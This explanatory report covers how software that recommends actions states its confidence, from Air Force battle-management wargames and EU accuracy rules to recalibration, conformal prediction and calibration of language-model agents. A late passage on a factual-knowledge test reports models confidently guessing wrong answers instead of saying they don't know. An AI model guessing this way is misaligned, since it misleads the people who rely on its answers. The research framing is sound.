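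### The US Air Force's DASH exercises

The US Air Force has run some of the best-documented public trials of software that recommends military actions. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies and a military software team spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons in combat. ExecutiveGov reports that in the first sprint, in April 2025, battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software.

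DASH 2, an Air Force wargame held in July 2025, is the closest match to the laptop list because its tools ranked the weapons available to attack a target. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software's error rates were similar to people's. About 70% of one vendor's recommendations were viable and valid, and the Air Force estimated that a single fix would have raised the share above 90%.

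Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the final comparison as one of speed, quantity and quality, but the published figures don't break quality down by rank. More than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. If 30% are invalid, that is around 90 invalid options per problem. They matter a great deal if some are at the top of the list, but hardly at all if they are all at the bottom.

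In the September 2025 DASH 3 experiment, the tools produced full courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel and routes. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans showed "97% viability and tactical validity". People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of their plans met the standard.

The comparison favours the software. It sets the best of seven teams' tools against people's typical performance, and the published accounts don't give the number of plans behind the 97%. The 95% interval would be 85% to 99.5% if the result was 33 out of 34, and about 96% to 98% if it was 970 out of 1,000. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training.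 They had an hour and worked with unfamiliar, unclassified stand-ins for real data. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up the briefing documents and spreadsheets beforehand. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

A valid plan can still fail, so 97% validity doesn't mean a 97% chance of success. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions", meaning imperfect plans that gave people a good start. An operator who saw "80%" beside such a plan might think it meant the chance of destroying the target.

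The 2026 exercises have produced even fewer figures on quality. In May, an event called MASH combined tools for identifying possible actions, ranking weapons and building full plans. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. The participants served as expert evaluators, but the article gives no figures for the improvement it describes in the plans. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in July that the data were still being analyzed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* covers another DASH event and mentions measures of how the work was carried out, but it also gives no accuracy figures.

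None of these accounts reports calibration or whether operators saw a confidence score. The Air Force could test such a score in peacetime. Experts could grade a random sample of plans from each confidence level without knowing a plan's rank, its displayed confidence or whether a person wrote it. That would check claims that a plan is valid. To check claims that a plan would succeed, the Air Force could run the sampled plans many times in a simulator that the vendors hadn't used to build their tools, though the results would be only as realistic as the simulator.

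### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some accuracy information from providers of "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and a helpdesk panel would probably not count as high-risk.

The law's accuracy rule, *Article 15* (European Commission), requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 15 doesn't mention calibration or prescribe a metric, but it requires the Commission to encourage the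 development of benchmarks and measurement methods. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a think-tank paper, treats the meaning of "appropriate accuracy" as an open question and points to the wide range of systems the law covers.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

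Unless later standards require more, a provider may be able to comply by declaring a simple accuracy rate, which could hide serious miscalibration. In the worked example, every displayed confidence is above 50%, so the software in effect predicts success for all 500 laptops and is correct for 400. Its accuracy is 80%, and would still be 80% if it had shown 99% confidence for every laptop.

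## Correcting scores after the fact, and showing sets instead

Once a team knows that isolation works on only 85% of the laptops marked 95%, it can show 85% instead. *Recalibration* does this for every score, using past outcomes to fit a rule that turns scores into probabilities. It doesn't change the software, so a customer can recalibrate a product whose formula is secret, as long as they can export its scores.

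### Four standard methods

In these formulas, z is the software's raw score and q is the corrected probability. If the software outputs only a percentage p, the team can use its log odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)).

- Histogram binning sorts the scores into groups and replaces every score in a group with the group's observed success rate.
- Isotonic regression also uses groups, but it picks their boundaries from the data. It minimises Σ (Yᵢ − qᵢ)² on the condition that a higher score never gets a lower probability.
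- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers: q = 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))).
- Temperature scaling adjusts only the temperature T in the softmax. For a single action's success probability, the formula becomes q = 1/(1 + exp(−z/T)).

The last two methods choose a, b or T to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Here is what the four methods do to the 500 isolations from the earlier test:

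| Displayed confidence | Isolations | Binning or isotonic | Platt (a = 0.40, b = 0.59) | Temperature (T = 1.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 60% | 66% | 53% |
| 75% | 80 | 75% | 74% | 68% |
| 85% | 200 | 79% | 78% | 76% |
| 95% | 200 | 85% | 86% | 88% |

Binning and isotonic regression agree because the observed rates already rise with the score. Platt scaling uses all 500 cases to set every number, which helps most where data are scarce. For laptops marked 55%, its 95% interval is 54–77%, compared with 39–78% from the 20 cases alone. But the narrower interval is right only if the true curve has the shape Platt scaling assumes. Temperature scaling can only move scores towards or away from 50%, so here it lowers the 55% even though isolation worked slightly more than 55% of the time.

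*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) proposed temperature scaling and compared it with the other methods on image and text classifiers. One network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5%. Using 5,000 images held back from training, temperature scaling cut this to 1.3%, histogram binning to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. A method with about 10,000 adjustable numbers fitted the noise in those images and raised the error to 25.5%. Temperature scaling had the lowest error in 10 of the 15 image tests, so adjusting one number was usually enough to correct these networks. That may not hold for action lists, where the software can be overconfident about one action and underconfident about another.

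Some software is underconfident. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that random forests rarely give scores near 0 or 1. A forest averages its trees' scores, so it gives 0 only if every tree does. Microsoft's guided response uses randomforests, so its raw scores may need to be moved closer to 0 or 1. The guide also warns against fitting a correction on the cases used to train the software, because the software does unusually well on those cases and the corrected scores would be too close to 0 and 1.

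### How isotonic regression creates ties

Suppose a team sorts its cases by score into five equal groups, with these success rates:

| Group, from lowest score to highest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 40% | 55% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| After isotonic regression | 40% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 70% | 90% |

The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both groups their average, 52.5%. That is between 40% and 70%, so the method stops. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the method as binning with learned edges.

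Cases in the two merged groups had different scores but now show the same number. If two actions on one list tie, the software needs another rule to order them, such as the original score. The tie loses little information here because, with 100 cases in each group, the 5-point gap has a standard error of 7 points and could easily be chance. Histogram binning would keep the 55% and the 50%, so some actions with higher original scores would rank below actions with lower ones.

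### When a correction changes the ranking

If the team fits one increasing curve for all actions, the order on the list stays the same, apart from ties. But using a single curve assumes that a given score overstates the chance of success equally for every action. Fitting a separate curve for each action avoids this assumption and can change the order. Suppose isolation works in 70% of the cases where the list shows 92% for it, and a credential reset works in 78% of the cases where the list shows 85%. After correction, the reset is ahead by eight points.

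Researchers have seen such reversals in classifiers with a separate curve for each category. Guo and colleagues found that binning methods tended to change the predicted category, which lowered accuracy. *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) reports that this happened very rarely.

If both numbers are sound estimates of the same outcome, the operator should see the corrected order. The old order came from scores the team now knows are wrong, and a list with 70% above 78% would look broken. But before reversing the list, the team should check how much data is behind each number. If the 70% comes from 200 isolations and the 78% from 50 resets, the 95% interval for the reset's lead runs from −5 to +21 points, and the screen should probably show the two as close.

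The other is confounding. If analysts mostly reset credentials in mild cases, the correction could turn a right order into a wrong one.

A list sorted by expected value doesn't have to follow the order of the percentages. The team should put the corrected probabilities into the value formula and tell operators what determines the order. With the penalties used earlier (100 points for failure, 10 for isolation and 3 for a reset), isolation has an expected value of −40 and the reset −25, so the reset still comes first.

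Standard tools can also introduce an error. For problems with several categories, scikit-learn corrects each category separately and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If watching were at 40%, rescaling would turn the 70% and 78% into 37% and 41%. The team can avoid this by treating each action as its own yes-or-no problem.

Even separate curves leave the optimizer's curse in place, but a last correction fitted only to top-ranked actions can deal with it.

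### Outcomes needed, and rare actions

According to scikit-learn, Platt scaling is most effective for small samples, and isotonic regression matches or beats it above about 1,000 cases. Histogram binning needs enough outcomes in every group, so five groups need about 700 in total if each needs about 140, as in the earlier calculation. Temperature scaling needs the least data but is imprecise with very little. With 100 isolations instead of 500, it could plausibly turn the 95% above into anything from about 78% to 94%.

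Separate curves need this much data for each action. A team that isolates 25 laptops a week collects 1,000 outcomes in 40 weeks, but if it wipes one laptop a month, it has only 12 outcomes after a year. If wiping has worked six times out of six, binning would display 100%, although the 95% interval starts at about 61%. The team could borrow the curve from a similar action, shrink the estimate towards the average for similar actions, or show "6 past cases" instead of a percentage. The first two options work only if the actions are similar. The third is the least likely to mislead, but it gives the operator less information.

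### Problems that recalibration can't fix

Recalibration fits scores to recorded outcomes, so a team has to define success first. For example, it can turn a similarity score into a probability of containment within 24 hours only after choosing that outcome and recording whether it occurred.

Recalibration also can't add discrimination, so the flat system that showed 60% for every laptop would stay useless. The four methods are global, in the terms of *Local Calibration* (2021), because they apply the same simple transformation to every score. They can't correct errors that cancel out between groups, such as those for the office and home laptops that all showed 80%.

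A correction fitted to the earlier confounded records would also keep their bias and still rank watching above isolation. The team would have to fit it to weighted or doubly robust estimates instead.

Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used to fit a correction come from the same distribution as later ones. If intruders adopt a new technique, the old correction will still give the old success rates. A correction fitted to one software version's scores may also not suit the next version.

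Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, designed a system that updates its correction as it runs. When the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, a person decides, and the system uses that judgment to improve its predictions and reset the threshold. It weights past cases differently because cases selected for human review aren't typical of future ones. On four datasets from language, vision, driving and robotics, it needed 25–81% fewer human judgments than the methods it was compared with. But the system assumes that the human judgment is always correct and immediately available, which isn't true of the outcome of isolating a laptop.

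### Conformal prediction

A team can also replace the percentages with a set of options that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods for building such sets.

Each past case needs a known right answer. For a diagnosis, a later test can supply one. For actions, nobody learns what the untried options would have done, so suppose that an expert panel picked the best action for each of 99 past laptops. The software gives every action a softmax share. The common version of the method, split conformal prediction, then works like this:

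1. For each past laptop, subtract the share of the panel's choice from 1. A high result means that the software gave the right answer little support.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n cases and a permitted error rate α, it is number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Suppose the threshold is 0.75.
3. For a new laptop, show every action for which 1 minus its share is at most 0.75, meaning every action with a share of at least 25%.

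If isolation, reset and watching have shares of 63%, 23% and 14%, the screen shows only isolation. If the shares are 48%, 29% and 23%, it shows isolation and reset.

The guarantee holds because, if the new laptop is like the old ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set includes the panel's choice. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the software's shares are, though bad shares lead to larger sets. The assumption that old and new cases are interchangeable (*exchangeability*) fails when intruders change their methods.

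The 90% is an average over cases. The set might contain the panel's choice in 98% of easy alerts and 82% of hard ones, so an analyst looking at a hard alert can't rely on the 90% figure. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that some applied papers wrongly call such sets "personalized". The rate can be even lower for rare actions. If wiping is the right choice for 5% of laptops, the sets could leave it out every time and still reach 90% overall.

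A separate guarantee for each action would prevent this but needs more data. With fewer than nine past cases in which wiping was right, a 90% guarantee forces the software to put wiping on every list. Avoiding that takes at least 19 such cases for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee.

Results are erratic when the number of calibration cases barely exceeds the minimum. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) builds 95% sets for ten types of decision made by AI research agents, with only 20–29 calibration cases per type. At that size, the threshold is always the largest result in the sample, so one odd case can determine the size of every set. With 20 cases, there is also about a 5% chance of drawing a sample whose sets contain the right answer less than 86% of the time.

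### What people can do with a set

Hullman and colleagues analysed how useful such sets are as advice. Unlike calibrated probabilities, a set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so there is no single best decision rule for someone who cares about the average outcome.

Suppose isolation is right in half of cases, reset in a third and watching in a sixth, and a 95% set contains only reset and watching. One analyst keeps the old proportions within the set and reserves 5% for isolation, which gives reset 63% and watching 32%. Another treats the two listed actions as equally likely. A third analyst decides on isolation first, then uses the set only as a check and takes isolation's absence from it as a warning. All three uses of the set are plausible, and they can lead to different actions.

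Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that someone who wants the worst case to be as good as possible should treat the prediction set as the list of possibilities, then pick the action whose worst result is least bad. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, study a related rule that minimises expected loss in the worst case that the guarantee allows.

The measured benefits of showing sets are small so far. In one image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues discuss, sets helped most on pictures unlike those the model had learned from. Even there, people were only 4 percentage points more accurate than with a list of top options and their scores. Sets may also have benefits that are hard to measure, such as reminding a hurried doctor of a condition they hadn't considered.

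### An experiment on narrowing people's choices

A system can also restrict the operator to the actions in the set. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire could then spread to healthy tiles nearby.

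An AI agent, trained on 150,000 simulated games, scored every burning tile. The system rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, added a small random boost to all but the highest, and let the player choose only from tiles that scored within a margin ε of the highest-scoring tile. At ε = 1 the player could pick any burning tile, and near ε = 0 the agent in effect made the choice. These sets aren't conformal and aren't guaranteed to contain the best tile. The researchers tried about 40 values of ε, with 400 games for each.

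Players did best with ε around 0.1. Their average reward, which fell as more tiles caught fire, was 29.65% better than that of people playing without help and 2.31% better than the agent's own. The agent alone did far better than unaided people, so most of the improvement came from its scores. The 2.31% gain over the agent suggests that people added something when choosing among its top options. That figure is probably a little too high, since the researchers picked the best setting and measured its advantage on the same games.

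Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that this was a toy game. Players also couldn't override the system, and in real work an operator may know something the software doesn't. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites earlier work on the risk that people who must choose from a set will do worse when they would have picked a better option outside it. For example, the analyst whose "intruder" was a colleague needs to be able to keep watching even if the set contains only isolation and a reset.

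### Sets of outcomes for each action

Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, avoid the need for a known right action by building a set of likely *outcomes* for each action. On the laptop list, with invented figures, the sets might be:

| Action | Likely hours until containment |
|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | 2–20 |
| Reset the user's credentials | 1–30 |
| Keep watching | 1–90 |

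A cautious team picks the action with the best worst case, here isolation, because its range ends at 20 hours.

Zheng and Jin require 90% coverage for the outcome of the action that the best-worst-case rule picks, because 90% coverage for each action separately isn't enough. Suppose each of the three ranges is too optimistic in a different tenth of cases. The rule prefers optimistic ranges, so, as in the optimizer's curse, it could pick the wrong one whenever there is one and fail in 30% of cases. Zheng and Jin prove that, if their coverage guarantee is all the team knows, the rule is the optimal choice for someone who wants a result they can count on in 90% of cases.

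Their method splits the logged data into three parts. It uses the first to train models of each action's outcomes, the second to settle which action the rule will pick in each case, and the third to adjust the ranges. The adjustment uses only cases where the logged action matches the rule's pick, with inverse-probability weights to correct for how people chose it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such extra splits avoid the optimizer's curse but use data less efficiently.

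Zheng and Jin tested the method on records of 64,000 customers, of whom a random two-thirds had received a marketing email. The software decided whether to email each customer, and the outcome was whether the customer visited the website. Coverage stayed close to the target at every level tested. The method also guaranteed a higher average payoff than a rival that predicted visits without considering the email. The method more often ruled out a visit from customers it chose not to email when the permitted error rate was low, and found more customers worth emailing when the rate was higher.

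The email trial assigned its actions at random, so Zheng and Jin knew the propensities exactly. A security team would have to estimate them from its analysts' habits, and the guarantee would be weaker if analysts had unrecorded reasons for their choices. The guarantee also doesn't limit the damage in the other 10% of cases. If the only outcomes are "contained" and "not contained", sets can leave out what the operator most needs to know, because an action that works 85% of the time and one that works 50% of the time could both get the set that includes both outcomes.

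## Confidence stated by language models that recommend actions

A security team can also ask a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, what to do about the laptop. If the team asks for a percentage beside each action, the model will write one. It produces "92%" the same way as the rest of its answer, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the figure doesn't have to be based on a count of past cases. There are other ways to get a confidence score from a language model, and each measures something different.

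| Method | A high number means | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage written in the answer | The model wrote a high number | Only the text |
| Probabilities of the output tokens | These words were likely, given the text before them | Token probabilities, which not every provider supplies |
| Agreement among repeated samples | The model gives this advice nearly every time | Several runs of the same request |
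| A second model that grades the advice | The advice fits similar past cases | Records of past cases |
| Classifier on the whole sequence of steps | Past runs that looked like this one usually succeeded | Token probabilities, and outcomes of past runs |
| Classifier on internal activations | Past runs with similar internal states usually succeeded | Access to the model's internals, and outcomes of past runs |

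A model's stated confidence may contain no information about whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model play a text game about household chores and state its chance of completing each of 64 tasks. At the first step, before the game had given any feedback, the model answered 50% for every task.

Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when the model answers with a single letter, such as A for isolating the laptop and B for resetting the credentials. The softmax probability of "A" then measures how likely the model is to write that letter. With free text, the probability is split between wordings of the same advice, such as "isolate the laptop" and "cut its network connection". Averaging over all the tokens in an answer also mixes the few that name the action with many that don't matter.

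The team measures agreement by sending the same request 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how many answers recommend isolation. The answers can all contain the same mistake, as an ensemble's votes can.

Runs can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the model. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing faults in computer clusters that always picks the most probable token, which removes the usual randomness. Repeated runs on the same fault still sometimes disagreed because the available log entries depended on when the analysis ran. For another fault, all five runs found the right cause, but none cited the log line that demonstrated it, so an engineer who checked the citations would not have found that evidence.

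### PACE-LM

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models that propose a root cause for a cloud service failure from a description of the incident. GPT-4, which also received similar past incidents, was right 43.4% of the time, and older models were right 22–31%.

The wrong answers were hard to spot. In one incident, machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. The cause was a bug in how the operating system numbered processors, but the model attributed the problem to outdated firmware and recommended updating it. An engineer who followed that advice would have wasted time updating the firmware while the service stayed down.

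PACE-LM therefore estimates a confidence for each proposed cause. It needs only the text of the proposal, so it works with models whose internals are secret:

1. The software searches about 98,000 past incidents for those whose descriptions most resemble the new one, and retrieves about 15 on average.
2. GPT-4 reads them, writes an analysis, and answers yes or no to whether they contain enough evidence to judge the new incident. The software repeats this and records the share of yes answers.
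3. GPT-4 then reads the proposed cause, writes another analysis, and grades the cause on its truth, its support in the past incidents and its usefulness to an engineer. The software averages several grades.
4. A rule fitted on 2,000 other incidents converts the two scores into a confidence.

The researchers tested the method on 3,000 incidents, and also tried leaving out parts of it:

| Version, for causes proposed by GPT-4 | ECE |
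|---|---|
| Both scores, with the fitted rule | 0.082 |
| Both scores, without the fitted rule | 0.118 |
| Grade only, with the fitted rule | 0.157 |
| Grade only, without the fitted rule | 0.261 |

For causes proposed by the older models, the full method's ECE was between 0.053 and 0.084. Asking about the evidence first helped because GPT-4 overrated wrong causes and underrated right ones when it had little evidence.

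An ECE of 0.082 is weak evidence by itself, since showing 43% for every cause would have given an ECE near zero. GPT-4, which had proposed and scored the causes, also judged which were correct by comparing them with the causes that engineers had recorded.

The best evidence for the method comes from people who compared proposed causes with recorded ones in the 80–100% confidence band. They rated 86% of the pairs as clearly or very similar. That figure falls within the band and is about twice the overall success rate, so the method did seem to pick out good answers. But nobody checked the lower bands this way, and the confidence applies only to the diagnosis, not the fix.

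### What has replaced it

PACE-LM worked from written records. Newer tools are *agents*, language models that work in steps, fetch live data and decide what to look at next. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several agents on 90 public test cases. With mid-tier 2026 models, simple programs that let the model choose what to examine named the faulty component on the first try in 65–77% of cases. Five published agents with hand-built procedures did so in 16–53%, partly because a fixed procedure can skip the decisive log entry.

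These figures aren't comparable with PACE-LM's 43.4%. Bi and colleagues asked models to name a component from a known list, often in deliberately broken systems, while PACE-LM's models had to explain real incidents in words. Bi and colleagues also graded the answers only for accuracy, so an engineer would still need a way to tell which answers were right.

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an incident assistant that does a similar job to PACE-LM but is not a Microsoft product. A prototype displayed the model's own confidence, which was uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario. The final version instead sets the confidence label by a fixed rule, based on the share of the agent's data requests that succeeded and how many kinds of reference material it found (standard procedures, similar incidents and background files). The label is "Very High" if every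 request succeeds and the agent finds at least two kinds.

This label measures how complete the evidence was. ARGUS named the right cause in all ten test scenarios, but reviewers judged its recommended fixes fully usable in only seven. In one of the others, the fix told the engineer to query a software registry that didn't hold the file in question. Applying the published rule to the published results gives this pattern:

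| Label | Scenarios | Fix fully usable |
|---|---|---|
| Very High | 7 | 4 |
| High | 3 | 3 |

The ten scenarios show that an agent can collect all the information it requested and still recommend a bad fix, but they are far too few to show that higher confidence labels generally accompany worse fixes. All six engineers the researchers interviewed relied on the diagnoses but questioned the fixes. Two found the label useful, while three ignored it or thought it harmful, largely because they wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right.

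### Classifiers on the whole run

An agent may take dozens of steps before it recommends anything, and a mistake in an early step can spoil all the later ones. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) therefore estimate confidence from the whole run. They record the token probabilities at every step and summarise them in 48 numbers, which describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how the run begins and ends, and how long it is. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past runs with known results, converts the 48 numbers into a probability of success.

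The next table shows results on two of the eight benchmarks, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and HLE (very hard exam questions). AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the confidence | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: AUROC |
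|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage written by the agent | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Classifier on the whole run | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On the hard questions, the agent's written percentages were off by 66 points on average. The classifier nearly eliminated this error but hardly improved discrimination. It had mostly learned that the agent usually fails on such questions. Temperature scaling did much worse, probably because it can't move a score from above 50% to below 50%.

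A classifier's estimate of the overall success rate doesn't carry over to other tasks. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained a classifier on a different exam and applied it to HLE, its ranking was as good as before (AUROC 0.645), but its percentages were badly calibrated (ECE 0.504). A security team that bought such a classifier would probably have to refit it on its own incidents.

The researchers also trained a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on an eighth, GAIA, which involves planning and using tools. They call the result a possible "universal reliability layer", which seems premature. Its ECE was better than that of a classifier trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by showing 50% for every task. Another language model judged which runs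 had succeeded and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, so differences of a few hundredths in ECE may not mean much.

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla instead used the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. One method averages the activations from the end of each action over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression to past successes and failures. The other measures how far the activations shift from one stage of the run to the next.

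The researchers tested three small coding models on three kinds of task (shell commands, database queries and Python functions), for nine settings in total. In each setting, one of the two internal methods had the best AUROC and Brier score, and in eight of the nine it was the method based on averaged activations. For the largest model on database queries, that method's AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.743 for the January classifier and 0.624 for token probabilities.

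The internal methods had the lowest ECE in only three of the nine settings, but this matters little because confidence scores can have a low ECE without distinguishing successes from failures. For one model on Python tasks, calibrated token probabilities had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002. Their AUROC of 0.520 and Brier score of 0.230 were about the same as if every task had been given the model's overall success rate of 35.6%. The averaged activations had a worse ECE (0.040) but a better AUROC (0.784) and Brier score (0.179).

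Reading activations adds almost no computation, since the model calculates them anyway. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed services such as ChatGPT don't have. The tested models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and the results may not carry over to those larger models.

### Training an agent to predict its own success

Hathidara's October study changed the agent instead of adding a classifier. The agent, a language model with 7 billion parameters, writes a confidence beside every action it takes. During training it makes several attempts at each task, and every step earns a reward of

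1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the Brier score turned upside down, so the agent earns most by stating the true chance of success.

Earlier work rewarded a model when its stated confidence matched the correctness of its current step. Hathidara uses the final outcome instead, because a step in a long task often has no single correct answer. For example, an analyst could contain an intrusion by isolating the laptop and resetting the credentials in either order, so a marker could not reasonably call either first step wrong. Anyone can check whether the team contained the intrusion. The final outcome is also closer to what a supervisor needs to know when deciding whether to let the agent continue.

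The drawback is that the label is cruder, because every step of a failed attempt counts as a failure, including the sensible ones. The number also depends on what the agent does later. "Reset the credentials: 30%" would mean that this agent succeeds 30% of the time when it resets the credentials and then continues in its usual way. A better analyst might succeed far more often from the same point.

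Hathidara tested four variants of the reward in the household game:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success rate of the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19–20% |

Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, presumably in part because failed attempts run longer. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning this base rate. The gains in the early steps are smaller, but they are better evidence that the agent learned to tell likely successes from likely failures.

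Hathidara then separated two skills, recognising which *tasks* will fail and which *attempts* at the same task will fail. Training improved the first skill. The second didn't clearly change in the household game, where AUROC within a task was 0.61 before training and 0.59–0.66 after. No variant met the target set in advance. In a different text game, the second skill improved somewhat in the first few steps.

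To rank actions, an agent has to compare different ways of handling the same case, such as isolation and a reset for the same laptop. Recognising hard tasks could help a team decide which alerts to give to a person, but it isn't enough to rank the possible responses to an alert.

### When a model is always certain

A team might let software act alone when its confidence is high enough and pass other cases to an analyst. Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, tested whether five general language models could be used this way. The models answered 10,238 questions about documents such as invoices, security logs and support tickets, and wrote a probability for every option. Each model gave the same maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of its answers.

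When a model gives many answers the same confidence, a threshold can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100% confidence to its answers on 500 alerts and is right about 94% of them, but the team requires 95% accuracy for automation. Any threshold accepts either all 500 or none. Accepting all 500 misses the target, and adding less confident answers would normally lower accuracy further, so the team can't automate anything.

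The 500 alerts might consist of 300 easy ones on which the model is right 98% of the time and 200 harder ones on which it is right 88% of the time. If the model had given the two groups different scores, the team could have automated the 300. Recalibration doesn't help, since it would change every 100% to 94% and all 500 alerts would still have the same score.

This happened to all five models at a target of 95%. At 90%, the team could have automated 74% of decisions with one model and 71% with another, but still none with the other three.

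Jothi was presenting a rival product. One of the Beveridge models, with only 0.4 billion parameters, could automate 76% of the decisions at 95% accuracy. More than half of the questions came from Jothi's benchmark. The general models ran with one prompt format, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to low, and the test included none of the strongest closed models. A different prompt, token probabilities or repeated samples might well break up the blocks.

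The Beveridge models also had trouble with unfamiliar material. Jothi acknowledges that on customer-support requests, the larger model gave a confidence of at least 80% to nearly all its answers, of which 88% were right. Zhang, Xiong and Wu likewise found that calibration did not carry over to unfamiliar material.

Asking a person for help whenever an agent's confidence falls below a threshold also assumes that the person can help. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* that the agent should instead estimate the chance that help would materially improve its answer. Suppose an agent is 60% sure about each of two alerts. An analyst could resolve the first in a minute by phoning the employee, but would have to guess about the second because the logs are gone. A threshold above 60% would send both alerts to the analyst, though only the first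 is worth sending.

The agent learns whether help was useful only when it gets help, which is the selective labels problem again. Kiyani and colleagues have the agent occasionally ask at random, even when help seems unnecessary. In tests on four kinds of task, their method asked for help much less often than an agent left to decide for itself, and it missed useful help about as often or less often.

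### Guessing is a separate problem

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often models guess rather than say they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort.

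A more accurate model can also guess more often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at maximum effort, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score, in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. That implies that it gave a wrong answer, rather than none, to roughly 69% of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. By these figures, Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

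None of this measures calibration. The rate ignores any confidence that the model states, as three invented systems show. Each faces 100 alerts and gives the right advice on 60:

| System | Alerts answered | Stated confidence | Guessing rate | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 100 | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| Declines most alerts it would get wrong | 62 | 97% | 5% | 0 |
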